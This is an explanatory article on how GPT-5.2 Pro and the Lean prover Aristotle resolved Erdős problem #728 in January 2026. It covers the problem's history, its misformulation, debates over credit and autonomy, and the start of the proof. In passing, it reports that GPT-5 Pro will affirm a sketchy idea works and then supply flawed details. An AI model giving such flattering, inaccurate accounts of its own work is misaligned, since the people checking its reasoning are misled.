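# Erdős Problem #728: the January 2026 proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle

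## Erdős problems, proof checkers and the two AI systems

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and three co-authors published in 1975. It asks when one product of factorials divides another (the factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it). Two AI systems settled it in the first week of January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned that into a proof that a computer can check step by step. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, ran both systems. The question was vaguely worded, and on 4 January Barreto announced a proof for one reading of it. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a proof of the version that mathematicians discussing the problem online thought Erdős had meant. *Resolution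 of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". The mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone, with several qualifications.

The significance of the proof depends a good deal on what an Erdős problem is and what it means for one to be open.

### Bloom's list

Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, often offering a cash prize to the first solver. Some prizes were a token $10, but a problem he thought hard or important could carry a prize of thousands of dollars. The questions were scattered across papers and letters, and nobody had a full list.

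Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a collection of Erdős's problems in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom wanted it mainly for private use, put it on a website for convenience and had ChatGPT write the code. The site opened with a couple of hundred numbered problems. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to every problem, and a community of professionals and serious amateurs formed around them. "Erdős problem" now commonly means a problem on this site, and the number 728 comes from Bloom's numbering.

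Bloom does not try to include everything. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it. Any other problem should usually make sense, and be of some interest, on its own. A few entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked to repeat. Bloom sometimes rewrites a statement into what seems the cleanest form, and asks readers to report any accidental changes to the content.

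By late January 2026, the database held 1,179 problems and classed 483 (41%) as solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026). On 17 October 2026, the database held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

These totals combine very different problems. Some have occupied whole subfields for decades, while others were, as Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős*, "obscure, forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". A problem of the second kind may have gone unsolved for fifty years with hardly anyone trying to solve it.

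The label "open" on the site may also mean that someone solved the problem and nobody noticed. Bloom attaches a disclaimer to open problems, explaining that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and asking readers to search the literature before putting in serious effort. In their part of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke offer a blunter working definition, that at least one professional looked on the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question, before coming across the paper that had solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

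Solutions get lost like this because many are small. A proof that settles a minor question may not merit its own paper, so it appears as an aside in a paper about something else. A 1981 article answered problem #1089 in a passing remark, and Feng and colleagues write that its authors seemed not to know they had solved an Erdős problem. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of the proofs were already years old.

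In a February 2026 discussion, Bloom called it "somewhat of a matter of taste" when a problem counts as solved, for instance where a proof covers all large numbers but leaves a finite computation for the small ones (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

### The ten solutions of October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney, by then at Columbia University, came across problem #339 while browsing the site. It seemed too approachable to still be open. The problem comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham with roughly 700 citations, any of which might contain the answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, a predecessor of GPT-5.2 Pro, a screenshot of the problem's page, and on the first query it returned a reference to a published solution.

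According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem labeled "open" on the site and asked it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They found existing solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others.

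None of the ten solutions was new. OpenAI researchers nevertheless said publicly that a model had "found" solutions to Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* notes that this was technically true, since the model had found them in the literature. But anyone who took the word "open" at face value would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems.

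The search was good work, and harder than it sounds. The solution to problem #1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Many readers had overlooked it, including the reviewer for the main index of mathematical literature. Most of the underlying argument was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify it. For problem #515, the relevant paper proved a more general theorem in different terminology and mentioned neither Erdős nor the question. A keyword search would have helped little in either case. Still, the October announcement had blurred the difference between finding a proof and devising one.

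People on the site became more careful afterwards. Bloom, Tao and others also started to post reports of unsuccessful searches for solutions by GPT-5 and similar models. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. Tao also set up a public wiki to track which problems AI had helped with, and how.

Despite this care, there was a second false alarm. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for problem #333, believing it was the first time a language model had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had solved the problem. Barreto conceded the mistake, said it was the second of its kind and called the experience "gut-wrenching". The proof of #728 came from Barreto ten days later, on the same website,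 so there was good reason to check whether a solution had already been published.

### A language model's proof and a Lean proof

GPT-5.2 Pro is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text and that answers questions by generating text. The Decoder describes it as OpenAI's most capable model in January 2026. It was a commercial product, so undergraduates and professors could use the same model. A ChatGPT Pro subscription gives access to the company's latest models, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Models of this type can spend a long time on intermediate reasoning before they answer. In one test that Bubeck and colleagues report, GPT-5 Pro worked on an optimization question for 17 minutes and 35 seconds and then wrote a correct proof. By September 2026, the research group Epoch AI was testing a pre-release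 version of a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on Erdős problems.

Such a model writes informal proofs, the kind that mathematicians publish. They use sentences and formulas and assume a trained reader, who fills in the routine steps and looks up the cited theorems. Sothanaphan's paper on #728, for example, gives only the word "Immediate" as the proof of its first lemma. This practice works well as long as somebody competent checks that the step is immediate.

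With language models, most of the work is in checking, because a wrong proof from a model reads much like a right one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection as Sawhney and Sellke, complains that even GPT-5 Pro, when given a sketchy idea, will say it works and then supply details that fail on inspection. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 open Erdős problems, let an automatic verifier discard the least promising answers, and had mathematicians grade the rest. Of the 200 answers that the graders could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed. That figure does not carry over directly to GPT-5.2 Pro, but it helps explain why a bare announcement that "the AI has a proof" was such weak evidence at the time.

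A proof assistant takes over the checking. It is a program in which the user writes out definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which then tests mechanically whether each step follows from the ones before it. Lean is the one that matters for #728. In Lean the central condition of the problem, as it stands in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, looks like this:

`a.factorial * b.factorial ∣ n.factorial * (a + b - n).factorial`

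The vertical bar means "divides". A proof of such a statement cannot skip a step just because it is obvious. If the argument has a gap, Lean reports an error until a person or program fills it. Once the whole file passes, readers no longer have to trust the author's judgement about individual steps, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one people care about.

Writing a proof in Lean makes it longer. The proof can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, but most research mathematics is missing from Mathlib and has to be built from the ground up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from the unit distance problem, another Erdős question, which an OpenAI model resolved. The informal proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because the informal proof could cite a deep theorem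 that the Lean version had to derive. Problem #728 was much easier to formalize in this respect, since the main classical theorem behind its proof was already in Mathlib.

Aristotle can use an informal argument as a guide and depart from it, so its Lean proof may differ from the informal one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), a paper on a different question, describes an example. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on a certain map never sending two different inputs to the same output, and Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof from the draft. The people working on the paper later noticed that ChatGPT's map did not have this property, even though the formal proof had already passed. They translated the Lean file back into ordinary language to find out what had happened, and saw that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with a different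 one that worked.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728 contained minor errors and that Aristotle fixed them automatically. The usual summary, that one system proved the theorem and the other checked it, is therefore slightly oversimplified.

### The arithmetic in the question

The question itself takes little mathematics to understand. The factorial of 3, written 3!, is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and 6! is 720. One whole number divides another if the division leaves no remainder. For example, 36 divides 720 because 720 = 36 × 20.

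The 36 is 3! × 3!, and the 20 is the number of ways to choose three objects out of six. Mathematicians call such a number a binomial coefficient. The number of ways to choose a objects out of a + b is (a + b)!/(a! × b!). This must be a whole number, so a! × b! always divides (a + b)!. When a and b are equal, as with 3 and 3, the result is a central binomial coefficient, and the proof of #728 relies mainly on these.

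Problem #728 replaces (a + b)! in this division with the factorial of a smaller number n, and partly compensates by multiplying by k!, where k = a + b − n is the shortfall. Division is then no longer guaranteed. For example, when a = b = 3 and n = 5, the shortfall is 1, and 3! × 3! = 36 does not divide 5! × 1! = 120. Erdős asked how large the shortfall, or gap, can be when the division does come out even.

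The answer involves the natural logarithm of n, written log n, which grows extremely slowly. It is about 6.9 when n is 1,000 and about 13.8 when n is 1,000,000. The two systems proved that for infinitely many values of n, the gap can be close to any fixed multiple of log n. With a multiple of 1 and n around a million, the gap would be about 14.

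## What problem #728 asks, and which version counted

In the version of problem #728 that people eventually agreed on, the question is whether, for every constant C, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) such that k = a + b − n is greater than C log n and a! × b! divides n! × k!.

With a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap a + b − n is 2, and 10! × 2! divided by 7! × 5! is 12, so this triple works. If a is 8 instead, the gap is 3 and the quotient is 4.5, so the triple fails. Log 10, about 2.3, lies between the two gaps, but that is a coincidence of small numbers and isn't much evidence about large n.

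Sothanaphan gives an equivalent form that looks less arbitrary. If N = a + b, then a! × b! divides n! × k! exactly when the number of ways to choose k objects from N divides the number of ways to choose a objects from N. In other words, one entry in a row of Pascal's triangle (the table of binomial coefficients) must divide another in the same row. In the first example, N is 12 and the entries are 66 and 792, which is 66 × 12. In the second, N is 13, and 286 does not divide 1,287.

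### A remark at the end of a 1975 paper

The question comes from *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, a 1975 paper by Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus in *Mathematics of Computation*. The paper is about the primes that divide central binomial coefficients. One of its theorems is that for any two odd primes, infinitely many central binomial coefficients are divisible by neither.

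The factorial question appears near the end of the paper by Erdős and colleagues, among "a few random remarks about divisibility properties of binomial coefficients", and is not one of the theorems. The review in Zentralblatt, an index of mathematical literature, lists three of the paper's results but does not mention the question.

The four could not prove some of the neighbouring remarks. They thought it certain, for instance, that (n + 2)! × (n + 2)! divides (2n)! for infinitely many n. They then recall an old result of Erdős on the simpler case without the factor k!. If a! × b! divides n!, then a + b is less than n + c log n, for some fixed constant c. This leads them to what they call a "curious problem", which has two parts.

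One part, which later became problem #729, asks whether the small primes alone are responsible for this ceiling. The other part is #728. Suppose that a and b are both larger than εn, where ε is a small positive constant, and that a + b is larger than n + c log n. The problem asks whether n! × (a + b − n)! can then be divisible by a! × b!.

They do not say which answer they expected or what values of ε and c they had in mind. But the two parts are clearly related. The factorial k! has no prime factor larger than k, so when k is around log n, multiplying by k! can cancel only small primes from the denominator. If small primes are the only obstacle, k! might be enough to remove them.

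### Where log n comes from

Erdős published the old result in 1968 as "Aufgabe 557" (German for "problem 557") in the journal Elemente der Mathematik. The proof of the ceiling is short and uses only the prime 2.

Every second number from 1 to n contributes one factor of 2 to n!, every fourth number contributes another, every eighth another, and so on. The total is n − s(n), where s(n) is the number of 1s in n written in binary. For example, 10 is 1010 in binary, which has two 1s, so 10! contains 10 − 2 = 8 factors of 2.

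If a! × b! divides n!, it cannot contain more factors of 2 than n! does. So

(a − s(a)) + (b − s(b)) ≤ n − s(n),

which rearranges to

a + b − n ≤ s(a) + s(b) − s(n).

Here a! and b! each divide n!, so neither a nor b can be larger than n. Each therefore has at most log₂ n + 1 binary digits, and at most that many 1s. So the gap is at most about 2 log₂ n, or 2.9 log n in natural logarithms. This is usually written as a + b ≤ n + O(log n), where O(log n) stands for something no larger than a fixed multiple of log n. When n is 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, the gap cannot exceed 39, even though a and b may be in the hundreds of thousands.

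Gaps of this order do occur. Erdős and colleagues state that, for some small constant c, the divisibility holds for almost every even n when b = n/2 and a = b + c log n. Carl Pomerance works out how large the constant can be in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, a note written after the AI proof. With n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, the divisibility holds for almost all m if k is at most η log m, for any fixed η below about 0.721. Slightly above that value it no longer holds for almost all m, and for a somewhat larger constant it never holds.

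The 0.721 comes from the inequality above. Doubling a number adds a 0 to its binary form, so s(2m) = s(m), and the inequality reduces to k ≤ s(m + k). In a typical large number about half the binary digits are 1s, so s(m + k) is roughly half of log₂ m, or 0.72 log m. Even if every digit is a 1, k can be at most about 1.44 log m. So when a! × b! has to divide n! alone, a + b can routinely exceed n by a small multiple of log n, but not by a large one.

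Putting k! back changes the count. The inequality becomes

(a − s(a)) + (b − s(b)) ≤ (n − s(n)) + (k − s(k)),

and because a + b equals n + k, those terms cancel. What remains is

s(n) + s(k) ≤ s(a) + s(b).

This condition only compares how many 1s the four numbers contain in binary, so it puts no upper limit on k. The same cancellation happens for every other prime p, with the sum of the base-p digits replacing the number of 1s. In the earlier failed example, n = 10 and k = 3 have four 1s between them, while a = 8 and b = 5 have only three, so a factor of 2 is missing and the quotient is 4.5.

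The extra factorial can make a difference even for small numbers. With a = 8, b = 6 and n = 12, the quotient 12!/(8! × 6!) is 16.5. The gap a + b − n is 2, and multiplying by 2! gives 33. Erdős's 1968 argument does not settle whether k! can still make the quotient an integer when the gap is far above the old upper bound.

### Why the literal wording is too easy

The question as printed has a trivial answer that doesn't involve prime factors. If a equals n, then k equals b, and the claim is that n! × b! divides n! × b!, which is always true. With n = 1,000, a = 1,000 and b = 500, the gap is 500, while log n is only 6.9. Both a and b are larger than εn for any ε below one half. The same trick works for every constant c once n is large enough, so the literal answer is "yes".

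Ruling out a = n would not help much. When a is n − 1, the quotient simplifies to n/b, which is a whole number whenever b divides n. For example, n = 1,000, a = 999 and b = 500 give a quotient of 2 and a gap of 499. Values of a above n can work too. For n = 10, a = 11 and b = 21, the quotient is again 2 and the gap is 22, more than twice n.

Tao describes the problem as "misformulated" in Erdős's wording, but the context helps explain the mistake. The sentences just before the question are about sums a + b that exceed n by roughly a multiple of log n. With a gap that small, requiring b to be larger than εn keeps a well below n, which rules out the trivial examples. The four probably had this situation in mind and wrote down only the lower limit on the gap. A note in Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements gives the same explanation: the version on Bloom's website was trivial because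 it did not require a + b to be within O(log n) of n.

### Repairing the question

Participants in the website's discussion thread settled on a version with two additions. Both a and b must be at most (1 − ε)n, and the constant C may be arbitrarily large.

The limit on a and b excludes the examples with a = n and a = n + 1, and those with a = n − 1 once n is larger than 1/ε. It also makes the original lower limit unnecessary. If a is at most (1 − ε)n and a + b is larger than n, then b has to be larger than εn. (This only makes sense for ε below one half, since otherwise a + b could never exceed n.)

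The condition on C matters just as much, because the 1975 paper already contains the answer for small C. Shortly before asking the question, the paper states that a! × b! divides n! for almost all even n when a and b are close to n/2 and the gap is a small multiple of log n. Whenever a! × b! divides n!, it also divides n! × k!, so a proof that worked only for small C would add nothing. The question becomes interesting once C is above the old upper bound, where a! × b! can divide n! × k! but not n! alone.

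The paper doesn't make clear what c means in the question that became #728. Within a few sentences, it uses c for a constant large enough to make the upper bound true, then for one small enough to allow examples, and then, in the question that became #729, for any constant. In the question that became #728, c appears with no explanation. Reading it as "any constant" matches the companion question and avoids an answer the four already knew, so I find it hard to see what else they could usefully have meant.

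The requirement of infinitely many triples also matters. For C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the triple n = 10, a = 9 and b = 5 satisfies every other condition, with a gap of 4 and a quotient of 2. This is one of the trivial examples with a = n − 1, and it is allowed only because n is small. For any fixed ε, there are no such examples once n is large enough.

Google DeepMind's formal statement fixes the question differently. It keeps the original lower limits on a and b and requires the gap to be between C log n and C′ log n. This rules out a = n when n is large, because the gap would then be b, which is larger than εn. This version is closer to the setting of the 1975 remarks than the forum's, which also allows gaps much larger than log n.

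### The theorem

The theorem that Sothanaphan writes up satisfies both repairs. Let C₁ and C₂ be any constants with 0 < C₁ < C₂, and let ε be any constant between 0 and 1/2. Then there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) such that

- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n,
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and
- C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

With C₁ = 100 and C₂ = 101, for example, infinitely many triples have a gap between 100 log n and 101 log n. Without the k!, no gap can be much above 2.9 log n, so these gaps are about 35 times that limit.

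The triples in the proof satisfy stricter conditions than the theorem requires. In each triple, b is exactly n/2 and a is n/2 + k, so both are very close to n/2. This is as far as possible from the trivial examples, in which a is close to n, and it is why the theorem holds for every ε below 1/2. The table compares the versions.

| Version | Limits on a and b | Gap k | Does a = n work? |
|---|---|---|---|
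| Erdős and colleagues | both above εn | above c log n, with c unexplained | yes |
| Forum's repair | both at most (1 − ε)n | above C log n, for any C | no |
| Google DeepMind | both above εn | between C log n and C′ log n | only for small n |
| Theorem in Sothanaphan | both between εn and (1 − ε)n | between C₁ log n and C₂ log n | no |

### What was left to judgement

A proof cannot establish what Erdős and his co-authors meant, and both Google DeepMind's page and Tao present the intended version of the problem as an interpretation. According to the page, the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", and Tao refers to the spirit of the problem as the website's community reconstructed it.

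Tao dates the reconstruction to "the last few months", but by Sothanaphan's account the forum was still sorting out the vagueness after Barreto announced the first proof on 4 January. So people were still deciding what the question was when they already had a candidate answer. If they had chosen a version to fit that answer, the claim that AI had solved the problem would be much weaker. Instead, they classed the first proof as a partial result and asked for more.

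People could also disagree about what a complete answer would be. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the question of how large the gap can be. On that reading the theorem is only a partial answer, since it shows that the gap can exceed any multiple of log n but gives no upper limit, and Tao pointed out that the same argument works for considerably larger gaps. But the question in the 1975 paper was only whether the gap can exceed C log n. The theorem answers that question completely by showing that it can, with the trivial cases excluded and C as large as one likes.

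## Who did what in the first week of January 2026

Barreto found the proof of #728 during a project with Liam Price. Quanta Magazine reports that the two, both in their early twenties, became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server (an online chat group) devoted to AI. Price had studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. In December, they began giving the newest models whole batches of Erdős problems, convinced that the models might be able to resolve some of them.

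They soon found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. So they learned to present problems as easier than they were, which Barreto calls "gaslighting" the model. Price would also ask a chatbot for a solution, give that solution to a fresh instance to check, and repeat the process until he had something that looked workable. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, and Barreto has helped him find mathematicians who can. Quanta describes this routine in general terms, so it is unclear how much of it was used on #728.

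### Two proofs in three days

The fullest account of the next few days is an appendix to Sothanaphan's paper, which draws on the discussion thread for #728.

On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced in the thread that he had a proof from Aristotle. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had based a Lean proof on it. Participants did not object to the logic, but they classed the proof as a partial result because it did not settle the version of the problem they came to agree on.

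On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its earlier argument could be upgraded to handle the version the forum had settled on, and received the response that it could. That alone was weak evidence, but Aristotle used the new response to produce a complete formal proof on 6 January. Boris Alexeev, another participant, ran Aristotle again the same day to simplify the proof.

There were two proofs of #728, and accounts don't always distinguish them. Quanta reports that Barreto and Price found a solution "by January 4", and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* also dates the first autonomous solution to 4 January. Tao's wiki gives 6 January. The forum judged the 4 January proof incomplete, and the 6 January proof is the one people now mean when they say that AI solved #728. Using the earlier date leaves out the forum's part, which people might count as human help.

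### Barreto, Price and Leeham

Sothanaphan's paper describes the two AI systems as "operated by Kevin Barreto", credits Barreto with producing the original proofs, and does not mention Price. Quanta treats the solution as joint work by Barreto and Price, with Barreto running Aristotle. These accounts are compatible, since one person can run the software and post the result in a shared project. But Quanta doesn't say which of them wrote the prompts for #728.

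Some accounts also name a forum user called Leeham as an originator of the prompts. Sothanaphan's paper thanks eight participants in the thread, including Leeham, for "fruitful discussion". It lists particular contributions by four of them, but Leeham is not among the four. This shows that Leeham took part in the discussion, but not that Leeham wrote a prompt or supplied any mathematics.

The same acknowledgements list Tao as having "suggested further ideas" under contributions to the write-up, so the remark is not evidence that he helped with the proof. Sothanaphan began the write-up only after the Lean proof existed. The acknowledgements also credit the user KoishiChan with a literature search done after the proof.

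### The supposed human observation

Around the time of the second proof, some people in the discussion came to believe that it was based on a human's mathematical observation. If so, the result would have been a collaboration, and the claim that AI had solved the problem autonomously would have been false.

It was easy to assume, mistakenly, that Barreto had passed on something useful from the public discussion of the problem. Several mathematically able people had been commenting in the thread, and the second attempt, which produced a better proof, came directly afterward.

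Barreto said this was a misunderstanding and that he had not given the model any human observation to reach the result. Tao then vouched that the proof was autonomous, which Sothanaphan says helped cement the consensus. The appendix does not describe the supposed observation or give Tao's basis for vouching for the proof.

The Lean proof can establish that the result is correct, but it can't show whether the main idea came from a model or from a comment in the thread. Finding that out requires the prompts, or the word of whoever typed them. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that this is a general problem with AI solutions to Erdős problems, because the extent of human guidance is often unclear and most of the prompts are unpublished.

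Barreto's word deserves some weight, since he had publicly conceded the mistake over #333 ten days earlier. The other participants had also read the thread as it happened and could compare the second proof with what people had written there. But the evidence that the ideas in the proof came from AI is testimony, which is weaker than the evidence that the proof is correct.

### What "autonomous" means

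No AI system decided on its own to work on #728. People were involved at several points, so whether the solution was autonomous depends on which parts of the work one counts. At least five tasks were involved:

1. choosing the problem
2. fixing its statement
3. supplying the mathematical ideas
4. judging the output
5. deciding to try again.

People chose the problem, but the choice required little mathematical insight, at least at the start of the project. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Price and Barreto began with open problems picked at random from Bloom's website. They were also trying many problems, and one on which the model made no progress would not have received this kind of coverage. Their selection therefore matters more for judging how often AI succeeds than for deciding who solved #728.

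People also fixed the statement. The forum agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and Barreto passed this on to GPT-5.2 Pro.

If Barreto's account is right, the ideas came from the AI systems rather than from a human, though it is hard to say exactly how much GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle each contributed.

Lean checked that each formal proof established its formal statement, and participants in the thread decided whether that statement was the right one to prove. Both checks were necessary. The first proof was also in Lean, but people had to recognize that it did not yet solve the problem.

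Barreto decided to try again. GPT-5.2 Pro would have done no further work on #728, such as proving a stronger theorem, without another prompt.

A solution is autonomous, in the sense relevant to #728, if AI systems supplied the mathematical ideas, even if people chose the problem, wrote the prompts and did the other tasks. Sothanaphan's appendix uses the word this way, since it treats only a human mathematical observation as a threat to autonomy.

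The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "autonomous", which suggests a system working without supervision, but it matches how mathematicians usually give credit. A colleague who recommends a problem may get a line in the acknowledgements, whereas someone who supplies the main idea is normally a co-author. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site, applies the same standard to his own work. He told Quanta that many of his recent papers should be mostly credited to AI, because "the ideas involved were ideas I did not come up with myself".

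### Two problems that people and AI solved together

The definition excludes some solutions involving AI, such as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's 2025 solution of Problem #848, which used GPT-5.

The problem concerns sets of whole numbers between 1 and N. Multiplying any two members of the set, or any member by itself, and adding 1 must give a number divisible by a perfect square larger than 1. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225, which is divisible by 25. Erdős and András Sárközy asked whether any such set can be larger than this one.

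People had already posted partial results in the thread for #848. According to Sawhney and Sellke, GPT-5 then contributed a key idea, to consider what happens when the set contains a number that doesn't fit the pattern. Suppose b is such a number and a leaves remainder 7 on division by 25. Then 25 does not divide ab + 1, so ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of some other prime, and for most values of a it isn't. Including b therefore means removing most of the original set. Sawhney and Sellke used this to prove that the answer is no for all sufficiently large N.

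GPT-5 contributed a mathematical idea to the proof of #848, perhaps the most important one. The two mathematicians also contributed mathematics, as did the people whose partial results they built on. So #848 is a collaboration under the definition, even though GPT-5 may have done the most difficult part.

Problem #1026 is less straightforward, because the answer depends on which part of the solution one means. Erdős asked for the largest sum of a monotone subsequence (one that only rises or only falls) of a given sequence. As with #728, the wording was vague. A computer can try all the possibilities for any particular sequence, so Erdős presumably wanted a general bound. Desmond Weisenberg, a participant in the thread, proposed asking what share of the total a monotone subsequence can always capture when the sequence contains n positive numbers. For n = 3 the share is two thirds, because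 any two of the numbers form a monotone subsequence and one can take the largest two.

Tao described the rest of the work on his blog in December 2025. Alexeev was working through the Erdős problems with Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof that the share is 1/k whenever n = k². KoishiChan found another proof within an hour. Tao then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good mathematical constructions, to estimate the share for other values of n, and guessed a general formula from the results. Another participant, Lawrence Wu, connected the question to one about packing squares into a larger square, and a recent paper on that problem supplied the missing theorem.

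Aristotle's proof for n = k² was autonomous by the definition. Weisenberg had fixed the statement and Alexeev had chosen to run the system, but the ideas in the proof were Aristotle's. The solution for all n was not autonomous, since Tao, Wu and the paper on packing all contributed to it. Saying that AI solved #1026 autonomously would therefore be partly true but misleading. It is safer to describe the proof of a particular statement as autonomous than the solution of a numbered problem.

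Being autonomous doesn't make a proof new, either. The result for n = k² turned out to be in a paper from 2016.

Tao later arranged AI's contributions to Erdős problems on a rough scale. It starts with completely autonomous solutions, which tend to be short and follow a standard technique. It then moves to AI modifications of existing solutions, such as upgrading a partial solution to a full one, and then to complex interactions between people and AI tools. It ends with difficult papers that people write by mostly traditional means, using AI for tasks such as code and references.

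Problems #848 and #1026 fit the third description well. Problem #728 falls somewhere between the first two, because its final proof improved on a partial solution. That partial solution came from the same two AI systems, and Tao's second category covers modifications of AI-generated solutions as well as human ones, so the improvement doesn't by itself mean that a person contributed to the mathematics.

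### Was the forum's clarification a form of help?

Even if nobody gave GPT-5.2 Pro a mathematical observation, I think there is a good case that the forum helped it in a way the definition overlooks.

People on the forum noticed that the first theorem proved fell short of what Erdős was asking, a fault that neither AI system had corrected. The proof was in Lean, so checking its steps again would not have revealed the problem. Recognizing that one has answered the wrong question can be a large part of the work in research.

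They also gave the model the repaired statement as a clear target. Without it, the model might have worked on another easy version of the problem.

Barreto's follow-up question may have helped as well. Asking whether the argument could be upgraded implied that it was worth keeping and that a stronger result might be within reach, though Barreto didn't know whether it was. He and Price had already found that GPT-5.2 did worse when they told it that a problem was open. If a model's performance depends on how difficult a problem is made to sound, an encouraging question could improve the result without containing any mathematics.

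The forum's repair of the problem statement supplied none of the mathematics of the proof. It specified what had to be proved, but didn't include the step that turns the question into one about central binomial coefficients, or the argument about digits and carries that follows.

Other solvers get this kind of help too. Nobody treats Bloom as a co-author when someone solves a question he has reworded. AI systems tested on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, get even more help. Bloom selected its 68 problems, and each system has to prove or disprove a statement already written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom still describe the systems as working autonomously. It is hard to see why the repaired wording should count as help with #728 if a statement that people set in advance doesn't count as help on the benchmark.

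In the benchmark, though, the statement is fixed before the system begins. For #728, the correction came after a first attempt, so the model had both a clearer question and its own earlier argument to build on. The model deserves credit for the resulting proof, but it did not work entirely without supervision, because people pointed out that its first argument wasn't good enough.

The reply seems right about the proof. If Barreto's account is accurate, the proof's mathematical ideas came from AI, and #728 meets the definition in a way that #848 does not. The objection is stronger against the broader claim that the systems could have gone from Erdős's wording to the intended theorem by themselves, which they didn't do. If Barreto had given GPT-5.2 Pro the repaired statement at the start, it might have found the full proof at once, or it might still have needed the first attempt and the correction.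 Tao's description, that AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt, is consistent with either possibility.

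## How the proof works

The proof shows that a suitable triple (a, b, n) exists without constructing one. It considers only triples of one convenient form, which reduces the question to one about the digits of a single number m, and then counts the values of m that fail. For large M, there are fewer failures between M and 2M than integers, so at least one m in that range must succeed. Most of the tools are standard in number theory and probability. The extra factor k! in Erdős's question is used in only one step, but the argument depends on it.

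### From factorials to binomial coefficients

Choose whole numbers m and k, and let

n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

The gap a + b − n is then exactly k, and the question is whether (m + k)! × m! divides (2m)! × k!. Write C(N, r) for the number of ways to choose r objects out of N. Rearranging the factorials gives

(2m)! × k! / ((m + k)! × m!) = C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k),

so the triple works exactly when C(m + k, k) divides the central binomial coefficient C(2m, m). With m = 5 and k = 2 the triple is the earlier example a = 7, b = 5, n = 10, and the quotient is again 12, now as 252/21.

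For m = 1000 and a gap of 7, C(1007, 7) must divide C(2000, 1000). Size is no obstacle, since C(2000, 1000) has 601 digits, according to MathWorld's *Central Binomial Coefficient*, and C(1007, 7) has only 18. But the division fails if C(2m, m) contains fewer copies of any prime than C(m + k, k) does. Small primes are the main risk, because C(m + k, k) can contain several copies of them. C(2m, m) usually contains many more, which Erdős and colleagues already described as well known in 1975.

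### Counting one prime at a time

One whole number divides another exactly when, for every prime p, it contains no more factors of p than the other does. The number of factors of p in N is the p-adic valuation of N, written vₚ(N). Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, for example, v₂(12) is 2 and v₃(12) is 1. The question about m and k therefore splits into a separate inequality for each prime:

vₚ(C(m + k, k)) ≤ vₚ(C(2m, m)).

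Two classical results make both sides manageable. One is Legendre's formula for the valuation of a factorial,

vₚ(N!) = ⌊N/p⌋ + ⌊N/p²⌋ + ⌊N/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. It extends the earlier count of factors of 2 to every prime, with one term for the multiples of p, one for the multiples of p², and so on.

The other is a theorem that Ernst Kummer proved in 1852. Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, an article from 2015, derives it from Legendre's formula. For the central binomial coefficient, the formula gives

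vₚ(C(2m, m)) = the sum over j = 1, 2, 3, … of (⌊2m/p^j⌋ − 2⌊m/p^j⌋).

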